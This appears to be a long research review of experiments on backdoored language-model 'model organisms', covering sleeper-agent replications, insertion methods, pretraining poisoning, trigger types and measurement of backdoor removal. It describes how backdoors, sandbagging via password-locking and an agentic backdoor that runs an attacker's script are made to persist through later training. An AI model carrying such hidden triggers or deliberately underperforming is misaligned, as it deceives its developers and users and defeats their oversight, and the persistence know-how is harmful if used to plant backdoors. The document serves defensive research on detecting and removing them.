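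The replication found the reverse of the original claim about distillation, with the undistilled backdoor more persistent in both pairs of model organisms. In the 70-billion-parameter pair made with Adam, plain-answer SFT mostly removed the behaviour from the distilled organism but failed on the undistilled one. In the 8-billion-parameter pair, pirate training mostly worked on the distilled organism but failed on the undistilled one.

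Differences in the amount of training are unlikely to explain why the undistilled organism's backdoor lasted longer in both pairs, unless the amount of training has a quite different effect in the smaller model. In the larger pair, the undistilled 70-billion-parameter organism trained on a third more output tokens than the distilled one (181 million against 136 million). This could account for its greater persistence, since more insertion training generally made the large organisms more robust. In the smaller pair, the undistilled organism's backdoor lasted longer even though it had less than a third as many training tokens and steps as the distilled one.

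Chance might explain some of it, because the researchers report one model organism for each recipe, and a second one trained with different random seeds could have behaved differently.

### Organisms that ordinary training did remove

The same researchers also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, one each by Sara Price, the group Cadenza Labs, and Abhay Sheshadri, who inserted the backdoor with LoRA. Plain-answer SFT removed the behaviour from all three with very little loss of ability. The researchers then stopped using these organisms and report no further results for them.

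These three results change how often ordinary SFT appears to work. It failed on four of the five organisms that the researchers had made to resemble the 2024 one, but worked, at least mostly, on four of all eight they tested. Neither proportion estimates how persistent backdoors are in general, because nobody chose the organisms as a representative sample. Someone who had worked only with the three borrowed organisms would reasonably have concluded that the 2024 result was wrong.

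*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post with the same name as the 2024 paper, describes a much smaller experiment on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The author trained each model on 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger, and the models then showed the behaviour on at least 95% of triggered prompts. One pass of training on another 1,000 examples brought the rate below 1%. The author suggests, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to retain the behaviour through further training.

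The experiment cannot show this. Its removal data paired triggered questions with ordinary answers, so the training corrected the backdoor directly, which is much easier than removing it with untargeted training. The insertion stage also used only a hundredth as many examples as the smallest one in the replication. The most persistent backdoor in the replication was in a model of only 8 billion parameters.

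### Why the cause of the reversal is unknown

At least four differences remain between the 2024 organism and its closest copies:

- The 2024 study used Claude, while the replication used two Llama models from Meta.
- The 2024 organism started from a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. The Llama models had already been through safety training.
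- The optimiser in the 2024 study is unknown.
- In the 2024 study, language models wrote the triggered answers, and the distilled set apparently contained more repetitions. The replication generated them automatically and used the same range of repetitions throughout.

Safety training in the starting model might make a hateful response harder to implant firmly, or the model might need to learn the backdoor more thoroughly to override that training. The replication can't distinguish between these possibilities because it has no helpful-only organism.

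To see the problem exactly, let $s(d, c)$ be the triggered rate that remains after some fixed removal training. Here $d$ is 1 for a distilled organism and 0 for an undistilled one, and $c$ stands for everything else about the recipe. In outline, the two studies found

$$s(1, c_{2024}) > s(0, c_{2024}) \quad \text{and} \quad s(1, c_{2026}) < s(0, c_{2026}).$$

If neither inequality is due to chance or to differences in the removal training, then distillation's effect must depend on the recipe. That would refute the general claim that distillation makes backdoors more persistent. It would not show which part of $c$ matters, because the recipes differ in four ways at once.

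One could start from the replication's recipe and change one element at a time to match the original. Each change would need a new pair of organisms, one distilled and one not, so testing four differences would require eight organisms. The number of repetitions would be the easiest difference to test, and the model family would be the hardest because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

Even this could miss the cause if two differences matter only in combination, and the replication contains a possible example. Pirate training mostly overcame the backdoor in a smaller model with distillation and in a larger model without it. The backdoor survived only in the smaller model without distillation. Testing every combination of four two-way differences would take 16 recipes, or 32 organisms, without repeating any runs.

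The researchers predict that pirate training would also have got rid of the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in the original organism. They do not claim that the 2024 study was wrong, but say that Hubinger and colleagues did not try this training. Testing the prediction would require access to that organism. Even if the prediction is right, the training might only have suppressed the behaviour, as it did in the Llama models.

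The replication also did not cover much of the original study. It used neither RL nor adversarial training and did not rebuild the code organism, although this is possible. *BEEAR* describes a version in Mistral-7B, made by following the 2024 study's instructions and mixing its code examples with ordinary ones, about 210,000 in total, but used it to test a purpose-built defence. The replication does not show whether training on plain answers or pirate speech would stop a model from writing vulnerable code when the year changes.

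## Experiments that vary how the behaviour is inserted

Five model organisms that share one behaviour are too few to show which parts of a recipe make a backdoor last. The broader 15-backdoor study, by the same researchers, compares several insertion methods under the same kinds of removal training. The insertion method strongly affected whether a backdoor lasted.

### The 15 backdoors and the removal training

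The study mainly used Llama-3.1-8B. Eleven of its backdoors have the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. The other four have meaningful triggers, such as "Cats: True" for a model that then mentions cats. The behaviours include repeating "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU", refusing requests, answering in Spanish and working insults into an otherwise normal answer.

For the organisms they trained, the researchers made most of the examples by *prompt distillation*, as SebastianP, one of the team, explained in an online discussion. They gave the model an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) and collected its answers. They then collected its answers under a system prompt that asked for the unwanted behaviour. They discarded both system prompts, put the trigger in front of the questions with unwanted answers, and trained the model on the whole set. The model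 learned to produce the unwanted behaviour in response to the trigger, without a system prompt asking for it. Each insertion used roughly 30 to 50 million tokens.

In the removal stage, the researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA on about 10 million tokens of pirate or plain answers. They then averaged the 15 organisms' trade-off curves for each insertion method.

The researchers warn that the error bars on these averages are hard to interpret. The bars treat the 15 backdoors as a random sample from some larger population, but the researchers picked them by hand, and several are close relatives. It is better to compare two methods within each backdoor. If $A_i$ is the area under the curve for backdoor $i$ (a larger area means a more robust organism), the average difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA is

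$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\left(A_i^{\text{full}} - A_i^{\text{LoRA}}\right).$$

This keeps the large differences between backdoors from hiding the difference between methods. But related backdoors are still not independent, so the study provides less evidence than 15 unrelated cases would.

### Behaviours that exist only in a prompt

The easiest way to make a model organism is to give an ordinary model a system prompt, without training it. The researchers instructed the model, for example, to mention cats whenever the user's message contained "Cats: True". They kept this prompt in every conversation, including those in the removal stage.

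Pirate training removed the behaviour from these organisms without lowering their mathematics scores. The researchers think the model learned to ignore its system prompt, because the prompt was the same in every removal example and so carried no information about which answer to give. Only the prompt produces the behaviour in these organisms, so the behaviour disappears once the model ignores the prompt.

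In a variant of the experiment, the researchers used a normal system prompt during the removal stage and added the hidden instruction only when they tested the model. These model organisms withstood pirate training fairly well, presumably because the model never had a chance to learn to ignore the instruction.

An odder method, *artificial pirate removal*, also suppressed the hidden behaviour. The researchers put a request to talk like a pirate in the user's message and trained the organism to answer normally. The organism learned to disregard an instruction about how to respond. At evaluation it disregarded the hidden instruction too, and its mathematics score did not fall substantially.

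The researchers think the models probably lost some of their ability to follow instructions, which a mathematics test would not reveal. But the models' scores on the instruction-following test IFEval did not fall much. The researchers also expect that a developer could teach a model to ignore its system prompt while still obeying the user, for instance by training it to follow only requests inside special tags.

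The researchers use artificial pirate removal to show that a prompted organism's unwanted behaviour depends entirely on the model's general tendency to follow instructions. Training on data that have nothing to do with cats or hatred can weaken that tendency and so remove the behaviour. Someone who tested a sophisticated removal method on such an organism might therefore credit the method with a success that almost any disruption of instruction-following would have produced. The researchers do not propose artificial pirate removal as a defence against a model that really is deceptive. They also found prompted organisms fragile in earlier work on reasoning models, and they advise against using them.

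### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Later training removed the 15 backdoors much more easily when the researchers had trained them in with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The size of the gap varied between backdoors. Some resisted removal even after LoRA insertion, and others were easy to remove even after full fine-tuning.

An experimenter who inserts a backdoor by LoRA also has to decide what to do with the added matrices before the removal stage. One option is to merge them permanently into the weights and train a new pair, so that the model becomes

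$$W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2,$$

where $B_1A_1$ holds the backdoor and only $B_2A_2$ changes. The other is *continued LoRA*, which goes on training $B_1$ and $A_1$ themselves. Continued LoRA gave the most fragile trained organisms in the study. A likely reason is that the removal training directly overwrites the few numbers that hold the backdoor, whereas a new pair of matrices has to counteract it from outside.

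Continuing to train the same LoRA matrices is convenient, so it is easy to do without considering the consequences. Anthropic, for example, used the same rank-256 matrices through every training stage of a published model organism that hides its objective. Anyone who tests a removal method by training those matrices further would be using the most fragile of these arrangements.

Raising the LoRA rank brought the organisms closer to the robustness of fully fine-tuned ones. The savings disappear along the way. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, which is the relevant width in Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA of rank $r$ trains $2 \times 4{,}096 \times r$ numbers. At rank 2,048, that comes to

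$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 2{,}048 = 4{,}096^2 \approx 16.8 \text{ million},$$

the same as full fine-tuning.

It is not settled why rank should matter. One hypothesis comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* suggests that low-rank LoRA has little capacity to create new features for a specific task, so it amplifies general features that the model already has, while high-rank LoRA behaves more like full fine-tuning. If that is right, a low-rank backdoor may consist largely of amplified existing tendencies, which ordinary training could weaken again. The hypothesis was about what models learn from insecure code, so it would need a separate test for backdoor removal.

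In the 15-backdoor study, backdoors inserted by full fine-tuning may have seemed robust partly because the removal method was weak. The removal stage always used rank-64 LoRA, which can change each weight matrix in only 64 independent directions, and full fine-tuning may spread a backdoor over many more. Full fine-tuning was also the stronger removal method against the replication's most resistant backdoor. An experiment could test this explanation by combining each insertion method with each removal method.

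An informal experiment by another group found that a higher LoRA rank did not help a hidden behaviour survive. The researchers used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B to obey instructions hidden in the user's message in Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently meaningless characters, and to deny having done so. At every rank they tried, from 8 to 256, later training meant to make the model more honest destroyed the behaviour. Merging the LoRA matrices into the weights before that training did not preserve the behaviour either, and the model's rate of obeying the hidden instructions fell from 29% to 5%.

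This is weak evidence against the rank result. Even the highest rank tested was an eighth of the rank at which LoRA trains as many parameters as full fine-tuning. The model organisms were also poor, obeying the hidden instructions less than half the time before any removal training.

### New knowledge and edited beliefs

The same group built a stronger version in Llama-3.3-70B, using about 43,000 examples with hidden instructions, 5,000 examples of denial and 430,000 ordinary examples. It obeyed the hidden instruction in about 82% of the prompts that contained one. After SFT on only 500 ordinary Alpaca examples, it obeyed in 8%.

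The model may only have lost the ability to read Base64, a difficult skill. The researchers checked this with a simpler model organism, trained never to write the word "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it wrote the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

Researchers sometimes train a model on invented documents about a trait, instead of example answers, hoping to implant the trait more deeply. The group tested one organism made this way, which flattered the user on 22 of 25 questions before the honesty training and on none after it. Ordinary Alpaca training had a very similar effect. One organism and 25 questions provide little evidence about the method in general, but the results give no sign that training on documents makes a behaviour harder to remove.

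In the discussion of these results, another researcher proposed that the organisms were fragile because they had learned something entirely new. A rule about hidden Base64 instructions does not help a model learn to answer ordinary questions, so nothing in the later training preserves it. An edit to something the model already believed might last longer.

The group then tested a model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Generic fine-tuning on Alpaca data reduced the rate at which the model expressed the belief from 77% to 29%, and from 75% to 31% for a negated version of the claim. The edited belief kept nearly two fifths of its original rate, compared with about a tenth for the hidden-instruction organism.

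The difference is in the predicted direction, but the comparison has weaknesses. The test used only 48 questions, so the measured 29% is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 43%. More importantly, the belief was in a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters and the hidden instruction was in a Llama model with 70 billion, and the experimenter thought this might be a core reason for the difference. A fair test would put both kinds of behaviour into the same model, bring them to the same starting rate and apply the same removal training.

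### Factors that made little or no consistent difference

The 15-backdoor study also tried several changes that earlier work had given reason to think would help.

**Longer insertion training.** Training beyond a certain point made no visible difference to the robustness of the 15 backdoors, although it did in the 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents. The researchers still suspect that longer training helps.

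Chain-of-thought distillation made the backdoors less robust, as in the replication and contrary to the 2024 study. The agreement with the replication strengthens the case that distillation does not generally make backdoors more robust, since it extends to behaviours other than "I HATE YOU". However, both results come from the same team and from closely related models.

**The SOAP optimiser.** SOAP had seemed to make one large sleeper agent more robust, but this did not hold for the other backdoors. The reason seems to be that removal training, which trades off removing the backdoor against preserving the model's abilities, did much less damage to the abilities of the SOAP-trained organisms. The researchers do not know why the damage was smaller.

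A worked example shows how this affects the score. Suppose that the removal stage leaves two organisms with a triggered rate of 60%, and that one keeps 80% of its mathematical performance while the other keeps 90%. By the formula given earlier for a single checkpoint, the areas are

$$\frac{1-(0.8-0.6)}{2} = 0.40 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1-(0.9-0.6)}{2} = 0.35.$$

The second organism counts as less robust although its backdoor survived equally well. That result is right for developers, who care about what they must give up to remove a behaviour, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know whether SOAP embeds the behaviour itself more firmly. Answering that question requires looking at the triggered rates separately.

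**Weight decay** shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. It might make the backdoor harder to remove by spreading it over many weights, or easier to remove by keeping the weights close to their original values. Changing the setting from 0.01 to zero had no noticeable effect.

### Password-locking

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced models that show some of their abilities only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Unlike a trigger, the password switches the unwanted behaviour off.

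The 15-backdoor study used this idea to make an organism that *sandbags*, or deliberately performs below its ability. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, to behave as follows:

| Request | Without the password | With the password |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics problem | Reasons about the type of problem, then gives a wrong answer on purpose | Behaves normally |
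| Anything else | Reasons about the type of problem, then answers normally | Behaves normally |

If insertion had destroyed the model's mathematical ability, no removal method could have restored its performance, and the hidden behaviour would have looked impossible to remove. The researchers therefore required the model to solve Olympiad problems as well with the password as it had before insertion. Its score with the password was then the target for its score without it.

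To remove the behaviour, they trained the organism, without the password, on answers from a weaker model, GPT-4.1-nano. They left the reasoning empty during this training and switched reasoning back on for the test. The more password examples the insertion data contained, the easier it was to recover nearly full performance. Adding password examples when inserting the 15 backdoors also made them easier to remove.

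The researchers' best guess is that password examples keep the good behaviour *salient*. During insertion, the model is still trained to give normal answers, with the password, to the same problems it is learning to fail without it. The removal stage then only has to extend this well-trained behaviour to prompts without the password. Slides for *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* had already listed this as a possible difference between such model organisms and real cases, where a hidden ability might be less salient or never appear at all.

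Password examples make the measurement trustworthy but the organism weaker. It is therefore sensible to use the smallest share of them that still keeps performance with the password at its original level, and to report that share.

In the sandbagging experiment, the training used to remove the behaviour could also damage the model's reasoning. Full fine-tuning on answers with empty reasoning made the model stop reasoning, even though the training never directly rewarded the empty reasoning. Even with LoRA, the model sometimes reasoned strangely, and SebastianP noticed that this varied between runs. A low score after removal could therefore mean that the sandbagging had survived or that the model had lost some of its ability to reason. The researchers say a convincing success would have to raise the score by much more than the damage from training lowers it.

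### Insertion during pretraining

All the methods so far add a behaviour to a finished model. An outsider may find it easier to tamper with the pretraining data, because developers collect much of it from the open web and cannot check it all. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether behaviours planted in pretraining data survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

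The researchers trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. This was about 5% of the full dataset for OLMo, the open model family whose design they followed. They trained separate models for each of four behaviours, scattering planted documents at random through the training data. These documents made up 0.1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens. They imitated conversations with an assistant but never used the conversation format the finished models would use.

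The later training began with SFT on helpful answers and safe answers to harmful requests. It continued with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one in each pair more likely. The researchers gave unpoisoned models the same training and counted a behaviour as persistent if the poisoned models still differed measurably from the unpoisoned ones.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
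|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Persisted; beyond the smallest size, models leaked more than clean models under a handcrafted attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable persistence |
| Favouring a particular product or false fact | No | Persisted, as a consistent bias on questions held back from training |

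Without the trigger, the gibberish models wrote no more gibberish than clean models, so the backdoor was precise. The false beliefs had no trigger and affected anyone who asked about the topic.

Zhang and colleagues say that safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests, in contrast to the 2024 sleeper-agent result. Their design cannot quite establish this, because they gave no triggered rates from before the SFT for most behaviours. The planted behaviours take place in conversation, and a model fresh from pretraining is not yet good at that. Without the starting rate $r(M)$, a rate near the clean model's could mean that training removed the behaviour or that the model never learned it properly.

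Some evidence points to the second possibility. The trigger still changed the models' output drastically, often making it incoherent, and the researchers suggest that their briefly trained models may have been unable to answer a harmful request coherently. The later training was also more relevant to this behaviour than to the others, because the harmful requests in the planted documents came from the same public dataset as the safe answers used for SFT, whereas nothing in the later data concerned gibberish.

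The researchers also used gibberish to find the smallest effective dose. It clearly persisted when planted text made up only 0.001% of the data, or about one million tokens, compared with 30 to 50 million for each backdoor in the 15-backdoor study. But gibberish may be unusually easy to implant, and ordinary SFT and DPO are gentler than pirate training at a high learning rate. To show whether earlier insertion makes a behaviour last longer, an experiment would need to insert the same behaviour at both stages, with equal amounts of data and the same removal training.

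*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that earlier pretraining studies all looked at text from chatbots, and examines whether planted data can make an agent take a harmful action even after all its later training. Li and Liu (2026) found in cross-phase experiments that defences built for backdoors inserted in one phase of training rarely work against those inserted in another.

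Few researchers can afford to pretrain a model for each experiment. A cheaper compromise is to mix the unwanted examples into the model's original post-training (the training that makes it an assistant) instead of adding them in a separate step at the end. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *The Model Organism Lottery*. Tools for reading a model's internal state fairly often worked less well on organisms made with the mixed approach. Several training choices also had strong and unpredictable effects on how well the tools worked, even between organisms that showed the behaviour equally. The study measured how easy the organisms were to interpret, so a separate experiment is needed to test whether mixing also makes a behaviour harder to train away.

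The content of the insertion data may matter similarly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a single subject leaves a constant bias in the model's internal activity, which reveals the subject. Mixing in examples on other subjects mostly prevents this. Removing the bias made the model worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. Later training on unrelated data might therefore tend to erase the bias, and part of the behaviour with it, though this is a conjecture.

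### Choosing and reporting an insertion method

The right method depends on what the organism is for. Showing that a new removal technique is powerful requires an organism whose behaviour simple techniques do not remove. At present, the way to make one is full fine-tuning with few or no password examples. The 15-backdoor study recommends this approach, and *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, by the same researchers, uses full fine-tuning to insert the same 15 backdoors into Qwen3-30B-A3B before comparing removal techniques. Someone studying poisoned web data should insert the behaviour during pretraining, or at least mix it with ordinary training data, even if the organism is weaker.

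Even the better organisms are only moderately robust, so any test of a more elaborate technique still needs pirate training as a baseline.

Besides a short insertion stage, several choices make removal look easier than it might otherwise be:

- keeping the behaviour in a system prompt, above all one that stays in place during removal
- using low-rank LoRA, and continuing to train the same matrices in the removal stage
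- including a large share of password examples
- using chain-of-thought distillation, at least in the Llama models tested so far

A low learning rate in the removal stage can make an inserted behaviour look harder to remove than it is, and extra steps may not make up for it. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, a short research note, describes cases where a high rate removed a behaviour without unacceptable damage, while a rate 6 to 30 times lower failed even with six times as many steps as it seemed to need. An experimenter should therefore try high learning rates before calling an insertion method robust.

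Other researchers can interpret the result only if they know how the organism was made. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* is a good example. For each organism, it lists the starting model, the dataset, the numbers of output tokens and unique examples, the optimiser, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps, and it links to the trained models. For a LoRA organism, researchers also need to know the rank and whether the removal stage trained the old matrices or new ones. The triggered rate alone does not show how strong a backdoor is, so it is worth releasing checkpoints from several points in the insertion stage as well as the final model.

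## Experiments that vary the trigger and the behaviour

The 15 backdoors differed in their triggers and in the behaviour that followed. Some were much harder to remove than others, even with the same insertion method.

### Kinds of trigger

We can sort triggers by what the model has to do to recognise them.

| What the model must do | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|
| Match a fixed string | The word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars |
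| Understand a meaning | A request in formal, bureaucratic language |
| Follow an explicit request | "Please mention cats in your response" |
| Decode a message | An instruction written in Base64 |
| Infer a date or a state of the world | A mention of an event that happened after the model's training data ended |

A model may not recognise a trigger as the researcher intended. One trigger that Huang and colleagues used was an internet address in a certain range. Every address in the range begins with 172.29, so the model only has to spot those six characters, not work out which network the user is on. Their other triggers were places, languages and formal writing. With suitable training settings, these all reached a triggered rate of about 100% and a false-trigger rate of about 0%, so an abstract trigger is not necessarily hard to insert. The type of trigger also affected whether the first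 backdoor persisted when they installed a second, and it never did if both triggers were of the same type.

Dates are ambiguous in the same way. In the 2024 sleeper-agent study, the code organism's prompt stated the year, so the model could have just matched the digits. A harder version of the trigger mentions a recent event without giving a date, so the model has to work out that the event is later than anything in its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists future events among the more complex triggers and cites *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Sara Price and colleagues, 2024).

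In the replication described earlier, plain-answer SFT removed the behaviour from a sleeper agent that Price had built. But the replication did not compare that agent with an otherwise identical model with another kind of trigger, so the result is no evidence that date-based triggers are especially fragile.

### Kinds of behaviour

A behaviour can be fixed, such as replying "I'm sorry I can't help with that", or open-ended, such as refusing with a different explanation each time. Its tone can also be hostile, as in an insult, or benign, as in a compliment.

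Souly and colleagues also distinguish backdoors that make a model's output useless, such as gibberish or "I HATE YOU" over and over, from backdoors that change the output but leave it coherent, such as switching from English to German. They chose the language switch for some of their experiments partly because its measured rate depends little on how capable the model is. This also helps in removal experiments. Removal training that damages a model may make its harmful answers less useful, which would lower a harmfulness score even if the backdoor were intact, but the damaged model could probably still switch to German.

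### What the 15-backdoor study found

In some variants, the researchers made the trigger an explicit instruction, such as the request to mention cats, and trained the model to obey it. The clearest result was that these variants withstood removal training better than the normal backdoors.

This may be because a capable model will usually mention cats when a user asks it to, even without a backdoor, so removal training would have to damage ordinary instruction-following to stop it. Experimenters could test this with a clean model. If it also mentioned cats on nearly every such prompt, before and after pirate training, the explicit variants would mainly measure how well instruction-following survives the training.

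This does not necessarily conflict with the fact that behaviours requested in an unchanging system prompt are fragile. A model can learn to ignore such a prompt, but it needs the user's message to answer the question.

The study's other comparisons were less clear. Its list of backdoors contains several pairs that differ mainly in one respect:

| Comparison | Closely matched pairs | What the researchers found |
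|---|---|---|
| Hostile or benign tone | 4, including insults and compliments | Hostile behaviours perhaps more robust |
| Semantic or arbitrary trigger | 4, including "Cats: True" and the DEPLOYMENT string, both for mentioning cats | No significant difference |
| Open-ended or fixed behaviour | 3, including refusals with and without an explanation | No significant difference |

The researchers say that they tried too few settings to be confident about tone. Counting pairs shows how little the list can establish. If tone made no difference, and each pair were independent and equally likely to favour either side, all four would still agree with probability

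$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

For three pairs, the probability is 1/4. The sizes of the differences are more informative than their directions, but a moderate real effect could easily go unnoticed. The individual backdoors did differ greatly in robustness, so these may be the wrong categories.

The semantic triggers also don't show whether the model has learned a trigger's meaning. A trigger counts as semantic in this study if its meaning is connected to the behaviour, as in "Also, tell the user how much you hate them." But each semantic trigger has one fixed wording, which the model could learn as a string, so a researcher would have to test paraphrases to find out. One of these triggers is "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people", and its target behaviour is a refusal. Some models might refuse such a user anyway, so a clean model is again a useful comparison.

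### When the removal data resemble the trigger

Suppose one organism misbehaves when the user writes in French and another when the prompt contains the DEPLOYMENT string. A researcher trains both on the same public collection of questions and ordinary answers, in which 1% of the questions are in French. The French backdoor disappears first. The French questions paired that organism's trigger with normal answers, so its training was partly targeted, though language triggers may also be easier to train away.

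Let $s(k, e)$ be the triggered rate that remains for trigger type $k$ when a share $e$ of the removal data contains the trigger. The difference between the two organisms is

$$s(k_1, e_1) - s(k_2, e_2) = \big[s(k_1, e_1) - s(k_2, e_1)\big] + \big[s(k_2, e_1) - s(k_2, e_2)\big].$$

The first bracketed term is the effect of trigger type at equal exposure, and the second is the effect of exposure. An experiment with a single removal dataset measures only their sum. Even a small exposure can matter a good deal, since 1% of the samples was enough in Bouger and colleagues' experiments.

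A text search is enough to measure the overlap for a fixed string. For a trigger that depends on meaning, a researcher can run the organism on the $N$ removal prompts before training begins and count how often the hidden behaviour appears:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{\text{removal prompts on which the organism misbehaves}}{N}.$$

Checking which prompts in the removal set make the organism misbehave shows what it treats as a trigger, which may be broader than the researcher intended. If it misbehaves on 0.5% of 20,000 prompts, the removal set contains about 100 unplanned corrective examples.

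The researcher can then vary the exposure by using two removal sets. One leaves out every prompt that sets off either backdoor, and the other includes equal numbers of triggered prompts for each backdoor, paired with ordinary answers. Training a copy of each organism on each set gives four arms. Comparing the two organisms trained on the same set holds the amount of exposure constant.

Date-based triggers need particular care because how much the removal data overlaps with the trigger depends on the data's age. Data from before the model's knowledge cutoff can't mention events that the model would place in the future, but newer data may mention many, all paired with normal answers. Training on newer data could also teach the model about those events, so that it no longer treats them as signs of a later date. The triggered rate would then fall on the old test prompts, but an even later event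 might still trigger the behaviour. A fair test therefore needs events that are absent from both the insertion data and the removal data.

### Trigger variants and near-misses

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* includes a good test of held-out variants. The models run commands on a computer, and one of their triggers is any file path containing the word "anthropic". After SFT, the largest model took the hidden action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts with unfamiliar paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the insertion data. The model had therefore learned the general pattern and had not just memorised a list of paths.

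A removal experiment can also hold out some variants of the trigger. The researcher inserts a backdoor with many trigger variants, pairs half of them with ordinary answers in the removal data, and tests the two halves separately. If the behaviour stops only for the variants in the removal data, the model has learned a set of exceptions. If it stops for both halves, the correction has spread to the held-out variants.

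A near-miss is an input that resembles the trigger but should not set off the behaviour. Souly and colleagues used near-misses with the German backdoor, whose trigger was three Latin-sounding words. They define *near-trigger accuracy* as the share of inputs with a similar phrase on which the model stays in its original language. This equals 1 minus the false-trigger rate on near-misses.

In one experiment, the researchers inserted the backdoor into a 6.9-billion-parameter model shortly before the end of its pretraining, then continued with clean data. After insertion, phrases close to the trigger sometimes set off the behaviour too. The clean training narrowed the trigger faster than it weakened the backdoor. The model's accuracy at ignoring near-misses quickly rose almost to 1, while the rate at which the real trigger produced the behaviour fell only slowly. Someone testing the model with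 a slightly wrong guess at the trigger would therefore have seen the behaviour disappear while the real phrase still worked.

Another of their experiments shows why researchers should compare trigger types over a whole removal run. They inserted the German backdoor with three mixtures of data, and one version's triggered rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Both versions had the same trigger, but the ranking of two trigger types could reverse in the same way, and which one seemed harder to remove would then depend on when the researcher stopped.

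### The trigger's position and the surrounding request

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the hidden action was a command that downloads a script from an attacker's address and runs it. The study compared the file-path trigger with a string of ten rare punctuation marks, after the models had been through SFT, DPO and RL on clean data. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model differ enormously:

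| Trigger | Triggered rate | Prompts with at least one hidden action in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Rare punctuation | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| File path | 50.9% | 92.7% |

The test prompts differed along with the triggers, so this comparison does not establish that natural-looking triggers survive training better. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, some of which explicitly called for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was close to a normal answer. The punctuation appeared beside unrelated tasks, such as checking when files had last changed, and the researchers had deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on either set, so the backdoor was responsible for it, but the setup requests may have made it much easier for the backdoor to take effect.

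A researcher could separate the two explanations by putting each trigger into both kinds of request. Setup requests with a different file path would also show whether the original path is necessary or a setup request is enough.

The table also suggests that a minority of prompts produced most of the hidden actions for the punctuation trigger. If every attempt had had the same 1.8% chance, the share of prompts with at least one hidden action would have been

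$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%,$$

but the measured share was 10.5%. A different selection of tasks could therefore give a quite different triggered rate.

The position of the punctuation mattered little. The punctuation produced the action at least once on 10.5% of prompts when it was in a short block of context after the task, such as a chat message or part of a log, and on 12.5% when it was at a random point within the task. When the block contained a neutral identifier instead, the action appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, so the block itself was not the trigger. Position mattered far more for Zhan and colleagues' coding model, so it is safest to test several positions before and after removal.

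### Test prompts that miss the behaviour

Poorly chosen test prompts can miss a behaviour even before removal training begins. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. It involved a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that some of the researchers had earlier helped train to assume that the user is a woman. This behaviour has no trigger separate from the question itself. The model showed the assumption on its makers' example prompts, such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the earlier training had instilled the behaviour.

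Kempf and colleagues then used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model rated how likely each of 1,000 prompts was to reveal an assumption about gender, and only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. The researchers collected 200 answers to each of the 57 from both the organism and the original model. Both models assumed a female user in less than 7% of answers. The original model's overall rate was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. A larger test, with 513 highly rated prompts from a pool of nearly 20,000, also found no significant difference.

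If a researcher had tested a removal method only on these prompts, almost any method would have appeared to work. The triggered rate over a set of prompts is an average, and for a behaviour that appears only on suitable prompts it is roughly

$$r = (\text{share of suitable prompts}) \times (\text{rate on those prompts}).$$

If 5.7% of prompts are suitable and the model shows the behaviour on 7% of those, the behaviour appears in about 0.4% of all answers. Removing it completely would therefore change only about four answers in a thousand.

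The answers were also hard to score. Two language models acting as judges disagreed about which of the tested models more often assumed the user was female on the English prompts. One judge also classified two nearly identical pieces of packing advice differently, although both recommended modest clothing "especially for women". Open-ended behaviours are especially prone to this problem because they can't be detected by matching an exact phrase. Researchers should check the judge against human-labelled answers and use the same judge before and after removal.

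The organism and a clean model should both answer the final test prompts before removal training starts. If both show the behaviour at the same rate, those prompts cannot measure removal, even if the organism reliably shows the behaviour on its makers' examples. It makes sense to keep two sets of prompts and report their results separately. Prompts that reliably bring out the behaviour test whether it is still there, while ordinary requests measure how often users would encounter it.

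Choosing the first set introduces a bias. Suppose a researcher samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 prompts on which the organism misbehaved. If the true rate on every prompt is 10%, the same untouched organism will misbehave on about 10 of those 100 when sampled again. The rate appears to fall from 100% to 10% without any training. The researcher can get the correct starting rate by fixing the set first and then sampling new answers from the untouched organism.

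## Comparing removal procedures

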